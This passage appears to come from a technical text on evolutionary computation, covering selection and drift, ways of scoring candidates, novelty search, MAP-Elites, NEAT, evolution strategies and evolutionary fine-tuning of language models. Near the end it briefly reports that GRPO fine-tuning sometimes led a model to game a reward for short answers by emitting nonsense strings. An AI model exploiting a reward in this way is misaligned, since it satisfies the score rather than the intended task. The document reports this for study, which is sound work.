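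Gardner reports the objection that the equation is empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballers' joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing by itself, since it follows from the definitions of its terms, but values it as a general definition of selection. The equation applies to any measurable trait, including one left out of the fitness function. If such a trait correlates with high scores, its mean will tend to change too, and this is how a correlated response begins.

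In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, Altenberg (1995) used Price's result to identify a gap in Holland's theorem about patterns in strings. Explanations of genetic algorithms had tacitly assumed that fit parents tend to have fit offspring. Suppose z is the score itself, and crossover and mutation scramble the parents so thoroughly that their offspring are no better than random strings. The covariance is still positive, because high scorers reproduce more, but the transmission term cancels the gain.

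### What drift costs and what it makes possible

Drift can eliminate improvements and also cause premature convergence, in which all candidates become nearly identical before the search has found a good solution. Crossing two identical parents only produces copies of them, so anything new has to come from mutation.

Convergence can also preserve mistakes. Goldberg and Deb consider problems in which each digit adds its own amount to the score. Suppose a one in the first position adds 128 points and a one in the last position adds 1. Early on, whether a string reproduces depends almost entirely on the valuable digits, so a one in the last position spreads or disappears with the strings that contain it. By the time the valuable digits are the same in every string, all the strings may end in zero.

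Mutation can repair one such error fairly quickly. If each digit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, some member of a population of 100 will correct it about every 10 generations. But if two wrong digits have to change together before the score improves, the wait is about 10,000 generations, and for three it is about 10 million.

Drift can shorten such waits when the intermediate steps do no harm. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that have the same fitness and are linked by single mutations. A population can drift through the network until it reaches a genotype one mutation away from an improvement. Schulte and colleagues moved a sorting program through such a network when they made 250 harmless edits to it.

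If the first of the two changes needed for the improvement is neutral, each occurrence has a 1% chance of spreading throughout a population of 100. The change occurs in such a population about once in 10 generations, so one that will spread fully arises about once in 1,000. It may need another 200 generations to spread, and then the second change comes quickly. The whole route takes a little over 1,000 generations, compared with about 10,000 for a double mutation.

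Whitehead and colleagues studied a protein trait that needs two mutations. They found that the second mutation may arise even while the first is still rare and on its way to being lost. If errors in making the protein occasionally produce the finished trait in organisms with only the first mutation, selection can favour that mutation before the second occurs. The same could in principle happen in an evolutionary algorithm if there is enough noise in how programs develop or behave.

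Drift may even carry a population through slightly worse genotypes. By Kimura's formula, a new variant with a 1% disadvantage has about a 1 in 300 chance of taking over a population of 100. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes a finite population as a cloud that wanders along ridges of high fitness from one peak to another. A very large population under strong selection passes through worse genotypes less often, and it may stay where it is if no better solution is close by.

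### Controlling diversity

The simplest way to reduce drift is to use a larger population, but each extra candidate must be scored, so doubling the population halves the number of generations a fixed computing budget allows. Other methods change which candidates compete with each other, or how strongly selection favors those with higher scores.

**Weaker selection.** Smaller tournaments and milder cut-offs give good parts from different candidates more time to combine before one candidate's descendants take over the population. Goldberg and Deb suggest starting with low selection pressure and raising it gradually. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014) describes a search for models in string theory that kept the mutation rate constant but raised it temporarily whenever the population had converged too early.

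An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Suppose a population of 100 contains two equally good variants in equal numbers. Without mutation, drift will eventually eliminate one of them. If four islands of 25 start with the same mixture and exchange no members, each island will lose one variant faster, but the chance that all four lose the same one is only 12.5%. Otherwise, both variants survive on different islands, and a later exchange can bring them together. Frequent exchange would make the islands behave like a single population. Goldberg and Deb warn that islands do not always solve the problem, because in some encodings crossover rarely joins the right pieces even when they are on the same island.

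In a cellular genetic algorithm, each candidate occupies a square on a grid and competes only with its neighbours. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) reports takeover times on a 20 by 20 grid, averaged over 1,000 simulations. Takeover slowed as the researchers raised the probability that the worse candidate would win a tournament. Distance also slows takeover. If the best candidate can spread only to the four adjacent squares and the edges of the grid join up, it needs at least 20 generations to reach the farthest square. Takeover would need about 11 generations in a fully mixed population of 400 with tournaments of two.

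Some selection rules protect diversity. Niching reduces the advantage of a type of candidate as it becomes common, so several good types can persist together. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* describes a rule that is meant to spread the population evenly over the range of scores. This prevents a complete collapse into one type, though drift can still remove variants with equal scores. Novelty search and quality-diversity methods go further by rewarding candidates for being different.

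### How differently two runs can end

Two runs with the same fitness function can end very differently in traits that the function doesn't measure. Gulayeva and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case because their function gave every string the same score. In each of their roulette-wheel runs with 100 random strings, every string had the same chance of filling the population, so two runs that start from the same strings have a 1% chance of ending with the same one. The final scores are identical either way, so they can't show whether the results differ. The time to reach uniformity also varied widely. With strings of ten digits, a population of 100 and one form of two-candidate tournament, the average was 396 generations and the standard deviation was 238.

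When the function does reward a trait, how much runs differ depends on the strength of the reward and the size of the population. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses a version of Kimura's formula for the chance that a variant starting with more than one copy takes over. Suppose half a population carries a variant with a 1% advantage. With 100 members, the variant takes over in 73% of runs, so two runs will end with different variants 39% of the time. With 1,000 members, it fails to take over in only about 1 in 20,000 runs.

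Repeated runs can resemble each other even in traits that nobody selected for. In Johnston and colleagues' simulations with square tiles, different runs ended with different shapes, but the most symmetrical ones won unusually often because mutation kept producing them. An observer who saw only the winners might wrongly conclude that the fitness function had rewarded symmetry.

Population size can also affect how evolution reaches a result. In Avida, a software system for studying evolution, programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Nobody has to pick the parents, because programs that copy themselves faster leave more copies. Chance also plays a role, partly because each new program in a full population replaces one chosen at random, as *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* explains. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*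 compared Avida populations of different sizes and found that small and large ones became complex in different ways.

One run is therefore weak evidence of what a criterion produces. Repeating the run many times shows which traits recur and which vary. To find out whether a trait recurs because of the criterion or because mutation often produces it, researchers also need results obtained without using the score, such as the random genotypes that Johnston and colleagues sampled.

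## How people score candidates

A selection scheme can act only on the scores it receives. A useful score has to describe the goal and distinguish between candidates that are all still far from it.

### Scoring a program with test cases

The most common way to score a program is to run it on inputs with known answers and count the correct outputs. Suppose a program must decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. A designer picks twelve test years, of which six are leap years (1600, 1996, 2000, 2020, 2024 and 2028) and six are not (1800, 1900, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2100).

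The table lists five programs that a search might produce. Checking whether a number divides the year takes five symbols, as in y mod 4 = 0, where mod gives the remainder after division. The scores in the last three columns include a penalty for each symbol, a common remedy for bloat.

| Program | Answers yes if the year is | Symbols | Tests passed | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.3 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
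| Never | (always answers no) | 1 | 6 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Fours | divisible by 4 | 5 | 9 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Four-hundreds | divisible by 400 | 5 | 8 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| No-centuries | divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 11 | 10 | 8.9 | 6.7 | −1 |
| Full rule | as for No-centuries, or divisible by 400 | 17 | 12 | 10.3 | 6.9 | −5 |

The full rule wins when the penalty is below 0.25 points per symbol. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the winner is Fours, which gets 1800, 1900 and 2100 wrong. Above 0.75, it is the program that always answers no. Whoever sets the penalty decides how many symbols a correct answer is worth, since the facts about leap years don't determine that number.

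The choice of tests matters just as much. If every test year fell between 1901 and 2099, Fours would pass all of them, and even the smallest length penalty would rank it above the full rule. The designer might still want the full rule, but that preference would not affect the search.

### Several goals at once

Designers can avoid fixing the penalty in advance by treating correctness and length as separate goals. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Fours dominates Four-hundreds because it has the same length and passes one more test. The Pareto front is the set of programs that no other program dominates, which here contains the other four. Multi-objective algorithms favour candidates on the front, and many also favour those with few close neighbours, to spread the population along it. At the end, a person picks a compromise from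 the front.

Keeping the whole front can preserve candidates that a single combined score would miss. No-centuries is on the front, but no penalty gives it the best combined score. The full rule scores higher when the penalty is below a third of a point per symbol, and Fours scores higher when the penalty is above a sixth of a point.

The method works less well with many goals. If candidates had independent random scores, a given candidate would have a 1 in 4 chance of dominating another on two goals, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance on ten. With ten goals, about 90 or more of a population of 100 would be on the front, leaving little basis for choosing among them.

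### Lexicase selection

A total score also doesn't show which tests a program passed. Four-hundreds scores lower than Fours and No-centuries, but it contains the part of the rule that No-centuries lacks. Joining Four-hundreds and No-centuries with an "or" gives the full rule. A search that selects on total scores may discard Four-hundreds before the two are combined.

Lexicase selection never adds up the tests. *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) gives the procedure for choosing one parent:

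1. Shuffle the test cases into a random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that do best on the first case.
3. Among those, keep only the ones that do best on the next case, and continue until one candidate remains or the cases run out. If several remain, pick one at random.

In a large population with equal numbers of the four programs other than the full rule, lexicase eliminates Fours if 1900 comes first. If 2000 comes next, only Four-hundreds is left. Over all possible orders, lexicase picks No-centuries 49% of the time, Fours 30% and Four-hundreds 21%. From the same population, tournaments of seven would pick No-centuries 87% of the time and Four-hundreds less than 1%.

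*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) calls programs like Four-hundreds "specialists", meaning that they do well on certain tests even if their total is poor. It also reports that lexicase did better than tournaments and other methods on two standard sets of programming problems. However, lexicase requires more computation. According to *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, in the worst case it must compare every candidate on every test, though running the programs usually takes more computation than selecting among them.

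In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) questioned whether lexicase is worth the extra computing time. They evolved formulas to fit data, with 500 formulas per population, 2,000 generations and 30 runs per setting. Errors in this task are continuous numbers that rarely tie exactly, so they used a version of lexicase that also keeps candidates whose errors are close to the best. When every generation used all the training cases, tournaments did clearly worse on two of three artificial problems, and their formulas grew up to four times as large as those from lexicase. When each generation used only a tenth of the cases, tournaments performed about as well as lexicase and ran much faster, and their populations became more diverse.

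The sampled runs did a tenth of the scoring and often produced formulas that worked better on new data. But on the smallest problems, sampling made little difference or made the results slightly worse. All the problems involved fitting formulas, so the results do not show whether tournaments can also match lexicase at writing programs.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about search methods that never test the same candidate twice. All such methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

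If three candidates, a, b and c, each score either 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. A method that tests a and then b finds a 1 in six of the eight. Another method seems cleverer because it uses the first result to choose the second test, going to b if a scored 1 and to c if a scored 0. It also finds a 1 in six of the eight, because a's score gives no information about the other two when every assignment is equally likely.

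Search can still be useful despite the theorem, because most of these assignments have no pattern and nobody wants to search them. *Antievolution Objections to Evolutionary Computation*, a Panda's Thumb blog post answering creationist critics, notes that people who use these methods normally care about one specific scoring function. A method beats blind sampling only if the scores have a pattern it can use. For mutation and selection, this means that small changes to good candidates must produce other good candidates reasonably often.

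A designer can create or destroy such a pattern without changing the goal. The eight-digit strings scored one point for each 1 they contained. Another designer might award 8 points to 11111111 and nothing to any other string. The best string is the same under both rules, but under the second, a string with seven 1s scores no better than a string with none. The search would have to test about half of the 256 strings on average to find the best one. With 100-digit strings, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, and the search would almost certainly never finish.

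### Rewards for intermediate steps

Intermediate achievements that make a later one easier to reach are often called stepping stones. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) measured how much rewarding them matters. They gave self-copying programs in Avida extra processor time for certain abilities.

The hardest logic function in their experiment was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a one wherever they match. The programs' only basic logic instruction was NAND, which outputs a zero only where both inputs are ones. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, more than any of the eight simpler functions. Performing a function multiplied the processing time a program received by a factor that rose with difficulty, from 2 for the two simplest functions to 32 for EQU.

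Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but perform none of the nine functions. The population then evolved for about as long as that program would take to go through 16,000 generations.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

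The populations rewarded only for EQU tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, against 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure. Fifty failures are compatible with a success rate of a few percent, but not with one near 46%. The gap between 46% and 34% could be due to chance. At least one population evolved EQU whichever one or two simpler functions the researchers stopped rewarding, so no single simpler function was essential.

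Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. The first program in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed that ability. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had broken the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried the resulting genotype. Yet when the researchers reversed this mutation in the program that performed EQU, it lost that ability. So even with well-chosen rewards, the route to EQU included a step that sharply lowered fitness.

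Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a function that could build on simpler rewarded ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but when an engineer wants a particular ability, someone has to find out which simpler abilities lead to it. Results from the 360 populations suggest that the list of simpler abilities can have gaps, at least when it includes several alternatives.

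### How much of the answer the score contains

Some scores contain the whole answer. To illustrate cumulative selection, Richard Dawkins wrote a program that turns random letters into the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" by scoring each attempt on how many letters match. The Panda's Thumb contrasts this with finding a short route for a drill that makes holes in a circuit board, where the score can be the length of the route. The same code works for any board, and its author doesn't need to know what a good route looks like.

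The Avida rewards fall between these two cases, because they specified which functions programs should perform but not how. In the 23 successful populations, the first programs to perform EQU depended on between 17 and 43 instructions to do so, and they evolved through different mutations. The researchers kept the other conditions the same, so the choice of rewards explains the difference between 23 successes and none. It does not explain why another 27 populations failed under the same rewards, since they differed from the successful ones only in their random numbers.

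### Deceptive scores and novelty search

Sometimes the candidates with the highest scores are further from a solution than some with lower scores. Researchers call such a score deceptive. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied this with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the goal when its time runs out. But the mazes had dead ends that ran close to the goal, and a robot stuck in one outscored a robot partway along the correct route.

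Lehman and Stanley replaced this score with a measure of novelty. The search keeps an archive of where earlier robots ended up, and it scores a new robot by its average distance from the nearest end points in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's end point, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and dist measures how far apart two end points are. After many robots have stopped in a dead end, another robot that stops there scores almost nothing. The formula does not include the goal. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

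| Maze | Selection by closeness to the goal | Random selection | Selection by novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | not tested | 5 of 100 |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random, while novelty search usually found a solution after testing tens of thousands of robots. In the medium maze, rewarding closeness and novelty search both always succeeded, but rewarding closeness took about three times as many tests.

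Removing two outer walls from the maze took away nearly all of novelty search's advantage. Robots could then keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search had worked in the closed maze because robots had few ways to reach somewhere new without getting further along.

The method still relies on its designers' choice to describe each robot by where it stopped, which suited the task of reaching a place. Even when Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into just 16 squares and treated all robots in the same square as identical, the search solved the maze far more often than selection by closeness had, though it took about three times as long. If they had described robots by the number of turns they made, the search would have favored unusual numbers of turns, with no particular tendency to reach the goal.

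### MAP-Elites

Novelty search keeps unusual candidates even if they are bad at everything. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, looks for the best candidate of each kind. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few features that can be measured in every candidate, and divide their ranges into cells to make a grid.
2. Generate some starting candidates. Score each one, measure its features and put it in the matching cell. If two fall into the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
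3. Pick an occupied cell at random, and copy and mutate its occupant.
4. Score the offspring and measure its features.
5. If its cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score, put the offspring there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the computing budget runs out.

Lehman and colleagues used a grid of this kind for their robots, with cells for height, width and mass. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes a more recent example, a search that evolves programs to shorten the text people send to language models. Its grid has 48 cells, which sort programs by how complex their code is and how much they compress the text. The researchers ran six islands with a grid each, so the search could hold up to 288 programs.

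Candidates compete only within their own cell, so the choice of features decides which candidates survive. In a grid that sorts leap-year programs by length, Fours and Four-hundreds share a cell, and only Fours survives. If the grid instead sorts them by how often they answer yes, both can survive, because Fours answers yes for one year in four and Four-hundreds for one in 400. The designer no longer has to guess which stepping stones will help, but must guess which differences between candidates matter.

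### People as evaluators

Some goals, such as making an attractive picture, are hard to turn into a formula, but almost anyone can choose an attractive picture from a screen. In interactive evolution, a person takes the place of the fitness function, as William Latham did with his shapes.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace the idea of people selecting candidates to Dawkins's biomorph program, in which the user clicked on the figure to breed from next. Dawkins had expected tree-like shapes and was surprised to get insect-like ones. In 1991 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics artist, bred images from mathematical expressions that compute the colour of each point from its coordinates. A supercomputer drew a screen of variants, and a viewer chose which to keep. Mutation could lengthen the expressions, so the images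 could become more complicated than Dawkins's figures, which were each defined by nine numbers.

The website Picbreeder let many people breed images together. A user chose among 15 images at a time and could publish the result for others to breed further. The genotype of each image was a network of simple mathematical functions that turned a point's position into a shade of grey. Users bred recognizable faces, cars, butterflies and a skull image that became well known.

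Woolley and Stanley used six of these images as targets for separate automatic searches, scoring candidates by how closely they matched the target. They used Picbreeder's own software and type of network, but raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Automatic runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
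| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The successful networks were also needlessly complicated. Those for the crescent averaged 26 connections, compared with 7 in the original. Woolley and Stanley think the search added a small piece of network for each small improvement in the match, whereas the users had kept images with an appealing overall structure, such as symmetry.

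The search may have failed because it measured similarity poorly. Woolley and Stanley tested this by giving it the correct network structure for the simplest image, leaving it to find only the strengths of five connections, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a better measure would have made the harder images even harder to find. The ancestors of the skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a search that accurately measured resemblance to a skull would have rejected all of them.

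The comparison between people and software is less fair than the table suggests. The researchers chose images that Picbreeder users had already bred, and those users might have bred a great many others instead. Woolley and Stanley say that a person who tried to breed the skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail. The experiment shows that a search can find something valuable that it could not have found if that had been its target, but it gives no reason to think that people are better than software at reaching a chosen target.

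People chose every parent in the skull's ancestry, which is as much control over selection as anyone could have. But those who chose the early images were not trying to make a skull. Their choices determined the result only in the weaker sense that other choices would have led to a different image.

### Fatigue and stand-ins for human judgment

People get tired and bored, and their standards shift as they look at more candidates. An automatic run in Woolley and Stanley's experiment could score up to 4.5 million images. At one image per second, a person would need 52 days without a break to score that many. The skull took 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 in total, and different users could share that work.

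Another response is to train a model on a person's choices and let it score most of the candidates. The person then needs to judge only a sample, and each new judgment can improve the model. Chatbot developers use a related method when they train models on human raters' preferences.

A model that stands in for human scorers can be accurate on ordinary candidates and still be unreliable in a large search. Suppose that one in 10,000 candidates is good, and that the model approves every good one and only 1% of the bad ones. Out of a million candidates, it will approve 100 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones. A search that breeds from the approved candidates may then spread the features that led to the wrong approvals.

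Other researchers have tried to automate judgments of what is interesting. Novelty search cannot distinguish an important new behaviour from a trivial one. In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed OMNI, which uses a large language model to choose which tasks would be interesting for an AI system to learn next. The model was trained on a large amount of human writing about what interests people, so no one has to rate each task. The selection reflects human taste only as well as the model has learned it.

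### Steering a run in progress

Between writing a score in advance and judging every candidate, a person can also watch an automatic run and step in occasionally. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, built an interface for doing this in searches where a language model writes the mutations. It draws the population as a family tree, summarizes the strategies behind the programs, and highlights any program that scores at least 15% better than its parent. The user can intervene in several ways:

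- Suggest: choose a parent and describe in plain language how the model should change it.
- Merge: choose two programs for the model to combine.
- Ban: stop a program from becoming a parent again.
- Pacing: let the search run freely, pause it between generations, or produce one program at a time.

A co-author used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days on a problem of routing traffic in a computing cluster. The first 92 programs evolved automatically, and the best scored about 44,000. He noticed that the top programs he inspected ran for at most 20 seconds, although the limit was 50. He told the model to make the programs keep searching until just before the limit, and the next one scored 44,500. Merging the original leader with a program that used a different strategy gave 45,000. The search ended with over 200 programs and a best score of 45,800. There was no comparable run without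 his help, so nobody knows how much of the later improvement an automatic search would have made.

Liang and colleagues also asked 12 people to use both EvoMaestro and the interface of ShinkaEvolve, an existing program-evolution system. On a seven-point scale, participants gave EvoMaestro an average of 6.2 for helping them understand the search, against 4.7 for ShinkaEvolve's interface, and they reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. The study did not measure whether they obtained better programs. ShinkaEvolve's interface offers no way to intervene during a run, so participants using it could only write down what they would have done.

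These interventions change which programs reproduce and what variation the language model tries, but not the scoring function. Liang and colleagues argue that such oversight is necessary because the person who writes an evaluator may not foresee every way a search can diverge from what they intended. To catch a divergence, though, someone has to look at the right program and understand it. The co-author, an experienced competitive programmer, had about 200 programs to look through and relied partly on a language model's explanations, which Liang and colleagues warn can be plausible but wrong.

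## Evolving neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. Programmers usually train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the network's error. To make these adjustments, the program uses a calculation called backpropagation, which works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error.

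Neuroevolution develops neural networks through variation and selection. It can evolve a network's weights, its wiring, its learning rule, or a recipe for combining networks that people have already trained.

### NEAT: evolving the wiring

Crossover is awkward for neural networks because the same network can have many genotypes. A genotype can list the hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs, in any order, and ten units have about 3.6 million possible orders. For example, the genotypes A, B, C and C, B, A describe the same network with three hidden units. If crossover swaps everything after the first unit, the children are A, B, A and C, B, C, and each has lost a unit that both parents had.

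In 2002 Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, introduced a method called NEAT that solves this by recording where each gene came from. It works as follows:

1. Start with networks that have no hidden units, only connections from the inputs to the outputs.
2. Mutate weights often and wiring rarely. One wiring mutation adds a connection. Another splits a connection by putting a new unit in the middle, with weights that keep the network's behaviour almost the same at first.
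3. Give each new connection gene the next number in a global count. Offspring inherit these numbers unchanged.
4. In crossover, line up the genes by number. The child takes each matching gene from either parent at random, and takes unmatched genes from the fitter parent.
5. Group similar networks into species, which compete mainly within themselves.

For example, a network might have inputs A, B and C and an output Z, with genes 1 to 3 connecting the inputs to Z. A mutation puts a hidden unit H between A and Z, which switches off gene 1 and adds genes 4 (A to H) and 5 (H to Z). Later, one descendant gains gene 6 (B to H) and another gains gene 7 (C to H). When these two mate, genes 1 to 5 match, and the child also gets gene 6 or gene 7, whichever the higher-scoring parent has.

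To assign species, NEAT calculates a distance between genotypes:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E is the number of unmatched genes with numbers higher than any in the other genotype, D is the number of other unmatched genes, and W is the average difference between the weights of matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genotype, though it can be set to 1 when both genotypes have fewer than 20 genes. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1, c₃ to 0.4 and the distance limit for belonging to the same species to 3. If the weights of the two parents above differ by 0.5 on average, their distance is 2.2, so they belong to the same species, but one more unmatched gene would raise the distance to 3.2 and put them in different species.

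Species matter because a new unit or connection usually lowers a network's score until its weights have adjusted. NEAT divides each network's score by the size of its species, and gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of these reduced scores. If one species has 50 networks that score 10 each and another has 5 that score 8 each, the two species get offspring in the ratio 10 to 8, even though the first is ten times as large.

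Starting small also removes the need for a penalty on size. Among the leap-year programs, the arbitrary value of that penalty decided the winner. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network needs at least one hidden unit to compute it. All 100 runs succeeded, testing an average of 4,755 networks and producing solutions with an average of 2.35 hidden units. On the harder task of balancing two poles on a moving cart, NEAT was five times as fast as the best method with fixed wiring. The maze robots and Picbreeder images described earlier also came from versions of NEAT.

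### Estimating a gradient from scores

NEAT suits networks with tens or hundreds of connections, but a language model has billions of weights. For networks this large, researchers mostly use evolution strategies, the branch that Rechenberg and Schwefel began. The modern version keeps one central network, scores many slightly altered copies of it, and uses the scores to estimate a gradient, the list of slopes that backpropagation would calculate.

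Let θ be the list of weights and F(θ) the network's score. Each altered copy has weights θ + σε, where ε contains one random number per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. The aim is to raise J(θ), the average score of such copies. With a single weight, the derivation goes like this:

1. J(θ) averages F(x) over all values of x, counting each value according to the height of a bell curve centred on θ.
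2. Moving θ shifts the curve but leaves F unchanged. The height of the curve at x changes at a rate of (x − θ)/σ² times that height.
3. The slope of J is therefore the average of F(x) × (x − θ)/σ².
4. Since x = θ + σε, this equals the average of F(θ + σε) × ε/σ.

The same steps apply to each weight in a longer list. Replacing the exact average with n random samples gives the estimate:

g = (1/(nσ)) × [F(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + F(θ + σεₙ)εₙ]

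For example, suppose σ is 0.1, the two random draws are +1 and −1, and the copies score 10.3 and 9.7. The estimate is (10.3 − 9.7)/(2 × 0.1) = 3, the slope of a score that rises by 0.3 when the weight rises by 0.1.

The program moves θ a short way in the direction of g and repeats the process. Each altered copy shifts θ by an amount that depends on its score, and the program then discards the copy.

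The method is easy to divide among many computers because no copy's score depends on another's. If every computer has the others' random seeds, it can regenerate their noise, so the computers only have to exchange one number per copy, its score. Computers that divide up backpropagation have to exchange gradients, which contain one number for every weight.

### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

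Each score gives information about only one random direction, and in a space with many dimensions almost all of a random direction is irrelevant to the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the resulting error for a score that changes in a straight line near θ, when the program tests each direction both forwards and backwards:

expected squared error = ((d + 1)/N) × ‖G‖²

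Here d is the number of weights, N is the number of random directions, and ‖G‖ is the length of the true gradient. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 directions, the error is typically about as large as the gradient. A single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights. With 30 directions, its error is about 750 times as large as the gradient.

Estimates this poor can still be useful because errors from different steps point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, while the gradient's contributions add up. Many errors also change the weights in ways that hardly affect the score.

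### From video games to learning rules

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train deep networks. Their method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440.

In the same year, Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber published *Deep Neuroevolution*, which used a genetic algorithm with mutation but no crossover. The evolved networks had over four million weights and played Atari video games about as well as networks trained by leading methods of the time. Each network's genotype was the list of random seeds that had produced its starting weights and mutations.

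Google's *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues, evolved the learning rule as well. The candidates were programs made of basic mathematical operations, scored on how accurately they classified data after learning from examples. Starting from empty programs, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the method that evolution usually competes with.

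### Breeding trained models

Model merging combines the weights or layers of existing models. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI used evolution to find how best to combine them. They wanted a model that could do mathematics in Japanese, so they used one Japanese model and two mathematics models as parents, each with 7 billion weights. One search evolved the proportions in which to mix the parents' weights. Another evolved a path through the parents' layers, so that a signal might pass through some layers of one model and then some of another.

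The model with mixed weights averaged 70.5 on nine Japanese language tests, compared with 66.1, 60.1 and 56.5 for its parents. Three models ten times its size averaged between 64.5 and 71.5. The model built only by rearranging layers averaged 53.2, lower than any of its parents.

Mixing weights avoids the problem of A, B, C and C, B, A because all three parents descended from the same model, so their corresponding weights still did similar jobs. But evolution may not be the most efficient way to find the proportions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past scores to choose the next test, gives competitive results with far fewer tests, particularly when only the proportions vary.

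### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. For tasks with checkable answers, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and backpropagation makes the better ones more likely.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tried evolution strategies instead, changing all of a model's weights. Each step tested only 30 altered copies, although earlier work on much smaller networks had used over a thousand. The task, Countdown, was to combine given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings. Both methods used the same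 number of training examples, and the researchers tuned GRPO separately for each model.

In a second task, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless they added a penalty for differing from the original model. Evolution strategies avoided this without the penalty. The researchers think this is because the method rewards a group of similar models, so an exploit that works for only one set of weights gains little.

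Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO and did not reproduce the advantage. GRPO did better in seven of eight combinations of model and task, usually by no more than about four points. Two models appear in both studies, with these accuracies on Countdown:

| Model | Method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
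|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Evolution strategies | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Evolution strategies | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | GRPO | 13.0% | 37.6% |

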